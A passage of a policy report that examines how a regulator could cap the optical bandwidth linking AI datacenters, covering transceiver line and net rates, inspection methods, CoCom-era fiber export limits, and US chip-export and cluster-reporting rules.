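The last row is vague because its 1.6 Tbit/s is a net rate, which excludes overhead. Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme 1.6T Transponder Module* calls it "client payload". At 200 billion symbols per second, the user's data alone takes up 8 bits per symbol. If the overhead is similar to that of the ZR modules, the line rate is about 1.9 Tbit/s.

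An inspector can look up the line rate of a ZR module in a public specification. But for routes over 1,000 kilometers, OIF (2025) expects devices to use custom modes, and a regulator would need the line rates of those modes from the manufacturer.

A line-rate cap sets a firm ceiling, since the user's data can't exceed the line rate. But a cap should normally use the net rate, because that is what carriers sell and what determines how long synchronization takes. Line rates would still be useful to inspectors who examine the light itself, because the symbols they would see include the overhead.

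### Devices with several speeds

Noise builds up on long routes and limits the bits per symbol, so many devices let the operator lower the speed to reach farther. Xenos, in *1.6 Tb/s is here*, reports trials of the WaveLogic 6 Extreme at 1.6 Tbit/s over 470 and 736 kilometers and at 1 Tbit/s over 13,500 kilometers. The 1.2 Tbit/s trial over 3,050 kilometers used Lumen's ultra-low-loss fiber, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025). If the device sent 200 billion symbols per second in every trial, each symbol carried 8 bits of user data in the two 1.6 Tbit/s trials, 6 in Lumen's and 5 in the longest.

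Some devices offer far more choices. Nokia lists over 400 line modes for one transponder. Cisco's longer-reach 800 Gbit/s plug-in module, an "800G ZR+", can be set to 800, 600 or 400 Gbit/s.

A rule could count the fastest speed a device is rated for, the speed the operator has configured, or the speed the route can support. Suppose a site has a cap of 10 Tbit/s and these twenty devices, with all figures as net rates:

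| Devices | Maximum rated | Configured | Supported by the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 400ZR modules on a 90 km link, set to 400 Gbit/s | 3.2 Tbit/s | 3.2 Tbit/s | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| Six WaveLogic 6 Extreme devices on a 3,000 km route, set to 800 Gbit/s | 9.6 Tbit/s | 4.8 Tbit/s | 7.2 Tbit/s |
| Four 800G ZR+ modules on a 700 km backup route, set to 400 Gbit/s | 3.2 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 3.2 Tbit/s |
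| Two 800ZR spares in a cupboard | 1.6 Tbit/s | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17.6 Tbit/s** | **9.6 Tbit/s** | **13.6 Tbit/s** |

The site complies only if the rule counts configured speeds. But the company can raise the site's capacity to 13.6 Tbit/s by changing settings if it has connected enough router ports to both ends. Plugging the two spares into the 90-kilometer link, with a matching pair at the far end, would raise capacity to 15.2 Tbit/s. The configured total is 37 percent below 15.2 Tbit/s, and the maximum rated total is 16 percent above it.

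"Configured" is also ambiguous. An 800ZR module can combine eight 100 Gbit/s connections from a router. If the operator sets up only one of them, the module still sends a full-size frame at 945.6 Gbit/s and marks the rest as carrying no user data. An inspector could therefore record 100 Gbit/s from the router or 800 Gbit/s from the optical setting. The operator could also add the other seven connections without changing the rate or width of the optical signal, so a monitor on the fiber wouldn't detect the increase.

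Counting the line rate that the route supports seems fairest, but that rate is hard to establish. Cisco warns that the reach of its modules depends on fiber losses and the design of the amplified line. A company could report a poor route, then raise the rate by improving the amplifiers or accepting a smaller safety margin. It could also build a station along the route, where one transceiver receives the signal and another sends a clean copy. Splitting the 3,000-kilometer route into five 600-kilometer sections should let the six Extreme devices run at 1.6 Tbit/s each instead of 1.2. That would take four stations and 48 more devices, all outside the site, and the count at the site would be 2.4 Tbit/s too low.

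A transceiver's maximum rated speed is the best default because it doesn't depend on settings or on equipment elsewhere. Lawmakers have used device speeds before, in old export limits on line speed and in the per-device thresholds in American chip rules. But a company with long routes would use up its allowance on speed it can't reach. A regulator could accept a lower figure for a device that the manufacturer has permanently limited, but not for one that the operator can reset. It should also require manufacturers to report any software update that adds a faster setting.

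### What belongs in the count

The simplest rule is to count each device whose light crosses the site boundary, whoever owns it. The rule covers a carrier's transponder if it is in the company's building. If the carrier's equipment is outside the site, the rule covers the company's short-range module that sends light to that equipment.

The same rule prevents double counting inside the site. Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme 2 x 1.6T 8 x QSFP-DD/QSFP-DD800 Module* describes a unit with two 1.6 Tbit/s line connections and eight ports for plug-in modules that receive data from routers. Eight 400 Gbit/s modules in those ports would fill both lines, and another eight would sit at the router end of the short cables. An inspector who added up the line connections and all the modules would get 9.6 Tbit/s for a 3.2 Tbit/s connection, so only the two line connections should count.

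Short-range devices inside a campus shouldn't count if both ends of the link are within the boundary, but a drafter can't identify them by type. OIF's 800LR specification, for example, covers 800 Gbit/s links of up to 10 kilometers, for use on campuses and between datacenters. The same module might join two buildings on one campus or two separate sites across a city, so the rule has to depend on where the module's fiber goes.

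Each site should count only the sending rate at its own end of a link. A regulator who wants the capacity of a whole network then has to halve the sum of the sites' counts.

Standby paths should count, like backup fiber, if they have their own transceivers. OIF's 400ZR specification includes line protection, in which a switch moves one module's light to a second fiber if the first fails. That module has two paths but can still send only 400 Gbit/s, so the rule should count it once. A cap on fiber pairs would count both paths.

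Spares are harder to handle because a company needs some for repairs but could quickly install them to add capacity. A rule could exempt a small number of spares if inspectors record the serial numbers and seal the spares in a container. To use one, the company would have to report the broken seal and hand over the failed device. A percentage allowance would be too generous at a large site. At the Epoch AI site with about 15,000 transceivers, 2 percent would be 300 spares, or 240 Tbit/s at 800 Gbit/s each. The limits should also cover company warehouses, since a van could deliver spares from there within a day.

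The count also has to include modules in ordinary routers. Nokia says its long-range 400G ZR modules fit the same router sockets as short-range ones but use much more power. An empty socket could therefore become an outside connection if the router can cool the module. Sealing every empty socket in a large datacenter would be impractical, so controlling the point where the fibers leave makes more sense.

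### Checking the inventory

Inspectors could trace the fibers inward from the boundary to the multiplexer, which normally has one input for each wavelength. At the standard channel widths, the main band of light on one fiber pair has room for 64 or 48 channels of 400ZR, or 32 of 800ZR. Xenos says 24 WaveLogic 6 Extreme channels fill it. Inspectors would therefore have to find at most 64 of these transceivers per pair in that band, however many the building contains.

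At the Epoch site, they could sample the inputs. If 1 percent were connected to a faster device than the company had declared, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be drawn from all the inputs, including those the company says are unused, because a list of declared devices wouldn't contain the hidden ones.

The inspectors would then identify each device by its model number, which gives the maximum speed, and its serial number, which distinguishes it from others of the same type. A plug-in module normally has both numbers on its label and in its memory, which the router can read. OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* standardizes communication between the module and the router, so inspectors could read many brands with the same equipment.

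The operator could replace a label or alter what its router reports, so inspectors also need the manufacturer's records of which serial numbers it made and who bought them. A regulator would have to collect records from many companies, because operators can buy 400ZR modules from several suppliers and the line system from others, as Heavy Reading's *Making IPoDWDM a Reality* (2024) explains. Even complete sales records would show only who bought a device, which may since have been resold or moved to another site.

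Readings from the module can help establish where its fiber goes. The router maker Juniper lists chromatic dispersion among the readings for a 400ZR module. Dispersion occurs because different colors travel through glass at different speeds, and in ordinary fiber it grows by about 17 picoseconds per nanometer with each kilometer. A reading of 1,700 picoseconds per nanometer suggests a link of about 100 kilometers, while a 2-kilometer campus link would give about 34. A company that declared a distant connection as an internal one would have trouble explaining the higher reading. The estimate is less reliable if the route uses another type of fiber or equipment that cancels dispersion.

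These readings normally reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. In 2026, OIF began a project to add authentication and integrity checks to communication between routers and modules. More projects on module management and optical security were only starting in November, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces* (2026). Such measures might make it harder for an outsider to tamper with a module, but a regulator needs protection against the module's owner, such as a digital signature that the owner can't copy or change.

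| Evidence | Could the operator falsify it? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Company's device list | Easily | Tracing fibers from the boundary |
| Serial number on the label or in memory | Yes, with some work | Manufacturer's records |
| Company's purchase records | Yes | Sellers' shipping records |
| Speed and dispersion shown by the router | Yes, by altering its software | Inspector's own reader or optical instruments |
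| Seal on a spare or an unused input | Only by defeating or copying the seal | Unannounced visits |
| Inspector's own trace of the fiber | Not during the visit, but the operator could change the connections later | Seals or permanent monitors |

### Close to capacity, but easy to move

Maximum net rate comes closer to usable capacity than a count of fibers or wavelengths, and it adjusts for new equipment. OIF's latest specification, 1600ZR, doubles the capacity of 800ZR on one wavelength, according to Semiconductor Today's *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA* (2026). One 1600ZR module would therefore count as much as two 800ZR modules. Unlike a cap on contracted capacity, a cap on net rate would also cover a company that lights its own fiber.

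A company could evade this count by installing transceivers after an inspection and removing them before the next one. Twelve 800 Gbit/s modules can carry 9.6 Tbit/s, fit in a shoebox and cost about $60,000 at the rough price used earlier. The company would also need matching modules at the other end and free channels on a working fiber, but a large operator may have both. The cap would therefore depend on sealing unused multiplexer inputs or monitoring the line permanently.

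Counting line rate suits companies that buy their own transceivers, since they already need inventories for repairs and warranties. A cap in this unit would also restrict their ordinary cloud links. In OIF's 2020 announcement of the 400ZR standard, a Microsoft engineer called 400ZR "a key enabler of Microsoft's regional architecture". A company that rents circuits may know little about the carrier's transceivers, so the carrier would have to report them.

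Co-packaged optics may make individual modules harder to count because they place the optical parts beside the switch chip instead of in a removable module. Xenos expects this design to help with limits on space and power. If manufacturers use it for links that leave a site, inspectors would have no separate module to count or remove. The rule should therefore define a transceiver by its function and count the rated speed of each optical port.

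Each 400ZR module lights one 400 Gbit/s wavelength, so a cap on modules has the same smallest workable limit as a cap on those wavelengths. That limit is low enough to restrict synchronous training of Llama 3.1 405B across two sites, but not low-communication training of the same model. A device count also can't measure how much of the installed capacity the company uses.

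## Western speed limits on fiber equipment for the Soviet Union

Western governments have already tried to limit another country's links by the speed of the equipment. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to decide together which technologies to keep from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. One of its tests for fiber-optic systems was how many bits per second the equipment could send.

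### A cable at four times the limit

In December 1989, the Soviet Union, the American telephone company US West and seven other companies announced plans for a 12,000-mile fiber line joining Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trans-Soviet Fiber-Optic Venture to Include US West*, the line would cost $500 million and would also connect Soviet cities to each other. The trade news service Tech Monitor listed British Telecommunications and Japan's Kokusai Denshin Denwa among the partners.

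The cable would carry 565 Mbit/s. In June 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fights Soviet Fiber-Optic Deal* reported that CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet Union any fiber system faster than 140 Mbit/s, about a quarter of the cable's speed. A US West spokesman said the cable's technology was five to seven years behind the state of the art and that current systems carried 1.2 to 1.7 Gbit/s. US West wanted the license, so it had a reason to make the equipment sound old, but if its figures are right, the limit was about a tenth of what the best systems could carry.

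The Commerce Department gave notice that it intended to refuse the license. It said the military could use telecommunications equipment to coordinate troop movements and weapons. Defense officials apparently also feared that the Soviet military would move its communications from microwave radio, which is relatively easy to intercept, to buried fiber. The British government refused licenses too. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1990 Jun 1*, a list of the prime minister's papers, includes a letter of June 5, 1990, with the reasons for turning down a trans-Soviet cable proposed by Cable & Wireless and GEC. This cable was apparently a separate project.

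A speed limit on fiber protects interception only indirectly, by keeping some traffic on older systems, because a slow fiber is about as hard to tap as a fast one. Some allies also doubted that interception was a proper reason for the controls. In the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, a French foreign ministry official says he understands the American objection but considers lost intelligence separate from CoCom's purpose. Data rate is much more relevant to a cap on AI links because it directly affects how long two sites wait for each other's updates.

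### What the control list counted

In May 1991, CoCom agreed to halve its list of controlled exports, effective September 1. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* reported that companies could sell equipment to bring the Soviet telephone system up to the American level of the 1980s. The most modern fiber systems remained banned.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994) give the US wording of the limit. The list covered digital transmission equipment designed for a "digital transfer rate" above 45 Mbit/s "at the highest multiplex level", or for a "total digital transfer rate" above 90 Mbit/s. Multiplexing here means combining many telephone calls into one faster stream, and the highest level is the final, fastest stream. The bureau's summary of its 1994 changes to this entry mentions only a new limit for modems, so the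 45 and 90 Mbit/s thresholds are probably older and may date from the 1991 list.

These thresholds aren't directly comparable with the 140 Mbit/s that the newspaper reported in 1990 as the most a company could ship. The thresholds determined which equipment was on the list, and governments could still license a sale above them.

The unit was easy to write into a list, and an exporter could check it against a product's specifications. The words "designed to operate" meant that a seller couldn't escape the limit by setting a fast device to a slow rate, an issue that also arises with today's programmable transceivers. The entry defined equipment by its function, including multiplexers and the repeaters that restore a signal along the way, and it applied to copper wire and radio as well as fiber.

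The drafters also seem to have noticed the gap between net rate and line rate. One note in the regulations, on technology for making transmission equipment in China, favored licenses for equipment with a digital transfer rate of up to 140 Mbit/s and a total rate of up to 168 Mbit/s, plus another 2 Mbit/s for operation and maintenance messages. The total rate limit is 20 percent above the transfer rate limit, about the same as the overhead of a 400ZR module. By giving both numbers, the drafters avoided an argument about which one a company should report.

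But the rate was only one of several tests. The same entry covered any transmission equipment with a laser wavelength above 1,000 nanometers, whatever its speed, and long-distance fiber systems normally use such wavelengths. It also covered equipment that put several wavelengths on one fiber or amplified the light directly. These techniques let an operator increase a fiber's capacity without making any single stream faster, so a limit on the fastest stream would not have covered them.

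The reported 140 Mbit/s limit had another gap, because it applied to each system and not to a route's total capacity. Four permitted systems on four fiber pairs would have carried 560 Mbit/s, almost as much as US West's cable. Needing four sets of equipment was a real obstacle on a line across Siberia, but it would be a much smaller one for a hyperscaler.

### Fast links out and slower links inside

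The controls also depended on where a cable ran. After the 1991 agreement, Tech Monitor reported that overland cable like US West's might remain barred, while an undersea system linking the Soviet Union to Western Europe and Asia might be allowed. Officials believed that American agencies could tap the undersea cable more easily. According to Tech Monitor, the American and British governments later backed a plan for two undersea cables, after blocking earlier plans to lay fiber overland.

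The United States still opposed a fiber line across the Soviet Union. *U.S. spy masters prevent sale of optic fibre to Soviets' experts* (Joaniddis, 1991) reported that a Commerce Department official had told a congressional commission that such a network would threaten American security. The United States changed its position after the Soviet Union broke up. *Allies Ease Curbs on Fiber Optics to Ex-Soviet States* (1992), from the US government's news service, reported an agreement in Paris on March 5 that would let the new republics buy "medium-speed" systems for traffic between cities.

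According to Tech Monitor, the American proposal would let companies sell medium-capacity links between the former Soviet republics and high-speed links from the republics to the rest of the world. It would keep restrictions on cables passing near military and nuclear facilities, which would still block the trans-Siberian line. CoCom approved fiber sales in June, subject to a separate decision on each one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Monitor Opened to Ex-Soviets*, an AT&T manager said the permitted technology was about ten years old.

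These reports don't specify how fast "medium" was, but the 1994 regulations give official rates for links to the outside world. The bureau's summary doesn't list those rates among that year's changes, so they were probably in force earlier.

| System or rule | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reported limit for the Soviet Union, 1990 | 140 Mbit/s |
| US West's planned cable, 1990 | 565 Mbit/s |
| Current systems, according to US West, 1990 | 1,200 to 1,700 Mbit/s |
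| Undersea links to the outside world, 1994 regulations | 565 Mbit/s |
| Links between approved countries and named cities, 1994 regulations | 623 Mbit/s |

Both outside rates had geographic limits. An undersea system could have no more than 10 kilometers of cable on land in the restricted country, or the shortest practical distance. The 623 Mbit/s rule allowed links only to listed cities. Links from Europe could end in Moscow, St. Petersburg and several other western cities, and links from Japan, the United States and other Pacific countries in places such as Vladivostok and Khabarovsk. With a few exceptions, neither kind of link could carry traffic between two points in restricted countries.

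Under these rules, a cable's route mattered more than its speed. US West's cable would have passed the speed test, since its 565 megabits per second was below the limit of 623. It would have failed the other tests because it crossed the whole country and its planners wanted it to connect Soviet cities.

The line was still blocked in September 1993, when the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pressed to Loosen Technology Export Rules* reported that US West feared Russia would turn to suppliers in other countries, such as Israel. US West eventually dropped out. Stan Cramton, who managed the company's Russian business, recalls in The Russia Program's *Stan Cramton* (2026) that it couldn't get approval for the switches. He says the other partners went ahead and completed lines from Moscow to Europe and to Vladivostok, though not as US West had planned. This is one participant's memory more than thirty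 years later, but if it's right, the controls delayed and changed the project without preventing it.

A cap on AI links could copy the distinction between destinations. It might allow fast connections from a datacenter to the public internet but set a lower limit on connections to other large AI sites. The ban on traffic between restricted points would be hard to copy, because training data could pass from one AI site to another through an ordinary datacenter, as it could on Microsoft's network.

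### How the number aged

A fixed limit can quickly fall behind the technology. In 1994, the bureau raised its modem limit from 19,200 to 28,800 bits per second. A single 800 Gbit/s transceiver now on sale can send data about 5,700 times as fast as the 140 Mbit/s fiber limit allowed.

In 1991 the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, said the rapid spread of some technologies was making the existing lists obsolete. But the review behind the new list took 16 months, and all 17 governments had to approve changes, so any one of them could hold up a revision. Some members were also wary of a timetable. A British defense official told the National Academies panel that automatic expiry dates were dangerous and that governments should review each item individually.

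As Western equipment improved, CoCom's limit became stricter relative to what the rest of the world was using, and exporters pressed harder for change. A cap on the total bandwidth of an AI site, by contrast, would become stricter as models grew and looser as compression improved, so a regulator would have to review it regularly and might have to raise or lower it.

### Suppliers outside CoCom

By January 1994, CoCom allowed exports of fiber-optic cable that could carry 30,000 telephone calls at once, but still controlled transmission equipment that could handle about 8,000. Odessey (1994), in *U.S. Still Seeks to Restrict High-Tech Telecom Exports*, pointed out that buyers needed this equipment to make good use of the cable. In effect, CoCom had stopped controlling the cable and was relying on its controls on transmission equipment.

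That works only if buyers can't get the devices elsewhere. AT&T had asked the Commerce Department in August 1993 to investigate, complaining that Israel, which wasn't a CoCom member, was already supplying China. In January the department found "foreign availability" for equipment up to 623 Mbit/s. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the investigative agency of the US Congress, explains that this means controlled countries can get enough equipment of comparable quality from outside the United States to make refusing a license ineffective. American law then required the government to lift its own controls unless it could persuade other suppliers to restrict their sales by May.

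CoCom closed on March 31, 1994. In April the Commerce Department created a general license that let companies export nearly all of this equipment to civilian users without applying for approval. GAO found that one of the main types, which CoCom had restricted by capability, could now go to civilian users in China "regardless of capability". The 45 Mbit/s threshold remained in the regulations, but it no longer determined whether a sale to a civilian buyer needed individual approval. The bureau kept a license requirement for military users while it negotiated with other suppliers.

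Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian, but the regulations didn't define "civilian". AT&T supplied network equipment to HuaMei, a Chinese joint venture that planned to demonstrate video-conferencing between hotels. A Chinese military agency was the main shareholder in the company that owned half of HuaMei. AT&T didn't ask the Commerce Department to review HuaMei, and it wasn't required to. An exemption for ordinary cloud traffic in a cap on AI links could cause similar trouble.

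An AI regime would also be vulnerable to outside suppliers, though how vulnerable depends on what it controls. If it restricted only sales of fast transceivers, one manufacturer in a country outside the agreement could undermine it. A cap on what each site may install would cover the devices no matter who sold them, as long as the site was in a participating country and inspectors could find the devices.

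### Refusing a sale and inspecting a site

CoCom's members withheld equipment from an adversary that had never agreed to a limit. They could do this without inspecting Soviet telephone exchanges, because the equipment hadn't left the West. A cap on AI links would apply to companies that already own fast equipment and can buy more, so a regulator would have to find out what they had connected. Unlike CoCom, the regulator could require the cooperation of those it was limiting.

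When governments approved a link, the rules were closer to those an AI cap would need. Under the 1994 notes on outside fiber links, the Western supplier had to supervise installation and maintenance, keep control of the spare parts and have access rights to all the equipment. If its government asked, the supplier had to inspect the system and report within a month whether all the equipment was still in place and in civilian use. For the links to named cities, it also had to submit a plan giving the quantities and approximate locations of equipment, followed by a map of the final cable route.

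British officials had doubted in 1990 that such checks were worthwhile. They told the National Academies panel that inspections would have to continue for the equipment's lifetime and that governments wouldn't be able to afford them. The 1994 rules gave much of that work to the supplier, which knew the equipment well but also hoped to sell the customer more of it.

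## Network speeds in United States chip and cluster rules

American regulators used a data rate again in October 2022, in an export rule that determined which AI chips a company could send to China without a license. They dropped the rate from that rule in October 2023. That month, President Joe Biden signed an order that used a different rate to define the large computing clusters that companies had to report. Neither measure capped links between datacenters, but their drafters had to decide what the speed applied to and how to add speeds up, as the drafter of a link cap would.

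### The 600 GB/s chip test

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for advanced chips to the export control list. The entry covered only chips that met two thresholds. The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits per operation had to be at least 4,800, which is the result for a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The chip also had to have, or be "programmable to have", an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s.

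The rule counts the total across all inputs and outputs, so a manufacturer gains nothing by replacing twelve connections of 50 GB/s with twenty-four of 25 GB/s. "Programmable to have" stops a seller from avoiding the rule by shipping a fast chip with a slow setting. CoCom's "designed to operate" did much the same for fiber equipment. "Bidirectional" means both directions count, so the threshold is 300 GB/s each way, or 2.4 Tbit/s, which is more than twice what two whole sites need to train Llama 3.1 405B synchronously.

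The rule counts only the chip's connections to chips other than volatile memory. It uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an exporter can check the rate without testing the chip. Relying on the manufacturer's own evidence is a weakness, although a manufacturer that wants to sell a fast chip has little reason to understate its speed.

The rule applies to each chip separately and does not add up bandwidth across chips, so a buyer could order any number of chips just below 600 GB/s.

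The entry also covered only chips that met both thresholds. According to Berkeley Lab, a second, less strict entry in the same rule covered any chip with a processing performance of at least 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. Slower connections alone would not have taken an AI chip out of the second entry, but that entry required licenses only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

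### How NVIDIA met the test

The rule only just covered NVIDIA's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and whose main connections carry exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, the month after the rule came out, NVIDIA began selling the A800 in China. The Express Tribune, citing a distributor's specifications, reported that the A800's transfer rate was 400 GB/s. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

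The H800 followed in 2023 as a version of the faster H100. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, put its transfer rate at around 300 GB/s, about half the H100's. TechPowerUp gave the same figure and compared it with the 600 GB/s of the H100's plug-in card version. NVIDIA declined to give the exact differences and said only that its 800 series was "fully compliant". An H100 scores far above the processing threshold of 4,800, so NVIDIA would have had to remove most of its computing power to get below it. Slowing the connections made the chip much less of a compromise for customers than that would have.

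As a rough calculation, suppose the chips in a cluster of A100s spend a tenth of a training run waiting for data from other chips in the same server, and the software can't fill that time with other work. Cutting the link rate from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s makes the wait one and a half times as long, which lengthens the whole run by 5 percent. Halving the original rate would lengthen it by 10 percent. The cut affected only the connections inside a server. Traffic between servers goes through separate network cards, which are much slower than those connections on either version of the chip and were often the tighter limit already. DeepSeek later reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

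The Bureau of Industry and Security had also learned that some chips outside the 2022 entry "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the bureau removed the parameter around which NVIDIA had designed its two chips for China. Fortune (2023) also reported that NVIDIA had made both chips specifically for that market.

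The new entry covers the most powerful chips under either of two tests, neither of which involves connections. A chip is covered if its processing score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", the score divided by the area of the silicon, is at least 5.92. A second tier covers some less powerful chips.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate | 2022 entry | 2023 entry |
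|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Applies | Applies |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Imaginary datacenter chip | 4,700 | 2,000 GB/s | Doesn't apply | Depends on density |

Counting each device separately also let a company buy many small datacenter chips that were together as powerful as the restricted ones, so the bureau added density. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the concern as buyers who "string them together". Density makes this harder, but the rule still doesn't add up a buyer's chips. Four chips that score 1,500 each total 6,000, and none of them falls under the entry.

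NVIDIA also designed its next chip for China around the new thresholds. The H20 scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which one part of the second tier begins, and its connections run at 900 GB/s, far above the abandoned limit. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the government required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Dropping the connection test had brought the A800 under the rules, but it had also left regulators with no general limit on chips with low processing performance and fast connections.

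### What companies asked about the transfer rate

In public comments on the 2022 rule's speed test, one commenter asked the bureau to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. The bureau replied that it "retains this parameter" and had clarified the notes. But the new entry doesn't contain the parameter, and the National Law Review also reports its removal. The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft. The request still shows that at least one commenter was unsure how to apply the phrase, even though it looks complete.

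Another commenter pointed out that a programmable chip cannot communicate or calculate until someone programs it, so its speed is theoretical. In response, the bureau considered a practitioner's guide to the old calculation but rejected it and rewrote the entry instead. A transceiver with hundreds of line modes raises a milder version of the problem the commenter described.

A third comment asked about chips for routers and switches that reached the thresholds. The bureau said it hadn't intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. This is almost the reverse of CoCom's approach, which restricted transmission equipment. Under this entry, a customer who accepted slower chips could still buy fast switches to connect them. For a link cap, the switches and transceivers matter more than an AI chip's own transfer rate, which is a poor guide to how much data leaves the building.

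### The duty to report large clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The department was to define "large". Until it did, the order covered any cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by datacenter networking of over 100 Gbit/s, if the cluster could perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. That is about 100,000 H100s if the operations use 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 if they use 8-bit numbers.

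The department proposed its own definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It raises the required network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, keeps the figure of 10^20 operations per second, and leaves out the co-location condition.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Computing power | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
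| "Transitively connected" | Yes | Yes |
| In a single datacenter | Yes | Not stated |

Companies would have filed quarterly reports that included any clusters they planned to acquire or develop in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had to answer within 30 days. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. This kind of advance notice would also suit a link cap, but the department's list of question topics doesn't include connections between sites.

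President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished its rule, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but not all of the proposal's legal basis, because the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the government survey industry. Neither threshold therefore defines a reportable cluster today, although the wording remains the closest American precedent for deciding when a network joins computers into one.

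### One port or the sum

The department specified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a company must ignore "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros. The department did not specify how to measure the 300 Gbit/s threshold. The rule refers only to machines "transitively connected by data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s, and it defines none of these networking terms in its list of definitions.

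The number could apply to one port, to everything that connects one machine, or to the whole network. The last reading makes little sense, because any cluster of this size would exceed 300 Gbit/s many times over and the test would exclude nothing. The other two give different answers for ordinary equipment:

| Network connections of each machine | Fastest port | Sum for the machine | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
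|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ports of 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | 3,200 Gbit/s | Yes on both readings |
| Sixteen ports of 200 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s | 3,200 Gbit/s | Only if the rule sums |
| One port of 200 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s | No on both readings |

Even the last row is open to argument, because the chip rule specified a "bidirectional" rate but the cluster proposal didn't specify whether to count one direction or both. A 200 Gbit/s port can send and receive at that rate simultaneously, so its bidirectional rate is 400 Gbit/s.

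The choice of 300 suggests that the department had single ports in mind. Manufacturers sell network ports of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so "over 100" separates the 100 Gbit/s generation from later ones, and "over 300" falls between 200 and 400. There would be no obvious reason to choose 300 as a threshold for the combined speed of a machine's ports. The department didn't explain the increase, though it invited comments on the thresholds until October 11, 2024.

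If that reading is right, a company could have avoided the duty by building the configuration in the second row of the table. This would take twice as many cables and more switch ports, but each machine would have the same bandwidth. Few companies would do this to avoid sending a quarterly email, but they would have a much stronger reason to do it if a cap would otherwise stop them from training across sites.

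### Sites joined through a third

Machines in a cluster are rarely wired directly to one another and instead connect through one or more switches. The word "transitively" covers these indirect connections. Two machines belong to the same set if a path of fast connections joins them, however many switches it passes through. To find the clusters, one can draw every machine and switch as a point and every connection above the threshold as a line, then add up the computing power of each connected group.

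The executive order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single datacenter. If a company had 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second in Wisconsin and the same in Georgia, it had two clusters below the reporting threshold, even with a 10 Tbit/s link between them. A company could also have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings, unless the department treated the whole campus as one datacenter.

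Without the co-location condition, the two sites could count as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which the company would have to report, even if they had no direct link. Suppose each site has a 400 Gbit/s connection to an ordinary datacenter in Ohio that does no training. Every step from Wisconsin to Georgia then exceeds 300 Gbit/s, so the sites are transitively connected. A company could use this detour to avoid a limit on direct links between two particular sites, but the word "transitively" makes the rule cover indirect routes too.

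It is less clear whether the department intended this. The rule text requires "data center networking", which could mean the network inside a datacenter or any network that connects datacenters. If it means only the network inside a datacenter, fiber between states wouldn't count as joining the sites, and dropping the co-location condition would do little more than remove doubt about neighboring buildings. The explanation at the front of the proposal says only "networking", which favors the broader reading. A drafter who wants to cover separate sites should say so, because dropping the condition while using an ambiguous phrase leaves room for either reading.

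The broad reading could also make clusters very large. Microsoft's AI network connects more than 400 datacenters. If connections faster than 300 Gbit/s join them all, they are one cluster, including the datacenters that only host websites. The same reading could even put different companies' datacenters in one cluster if carriers' networks link them, although each company would presumably report only the machines it owned.

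This does little harm in a reporting duty, since a company can explain in its answers which sites actually train together. It matters much more if a regime limits the computing power of each cluster. A single 400 Gbit/s wavelength would then make two sites count as one cluster, though it would take about 16 seconds to carry one set of updates for Llama 3.1 405B. If each batch took 6.2 seconds to calculate and the transfer did not overlap with the calculation, the run would take 3.6 times as long as at one site.

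Conversely, the threshold can miss a very large connection if it applies to each link separately. Fifty wavelengths of 200 Gbit/s carry 10 Tbit/s between two sites, but a rule that ignores every connection at or below 300 Gbit/s would ignore all of them. Transitivity doesn't fix this, because it follows connections end to end and doesn't add up parallel ones.

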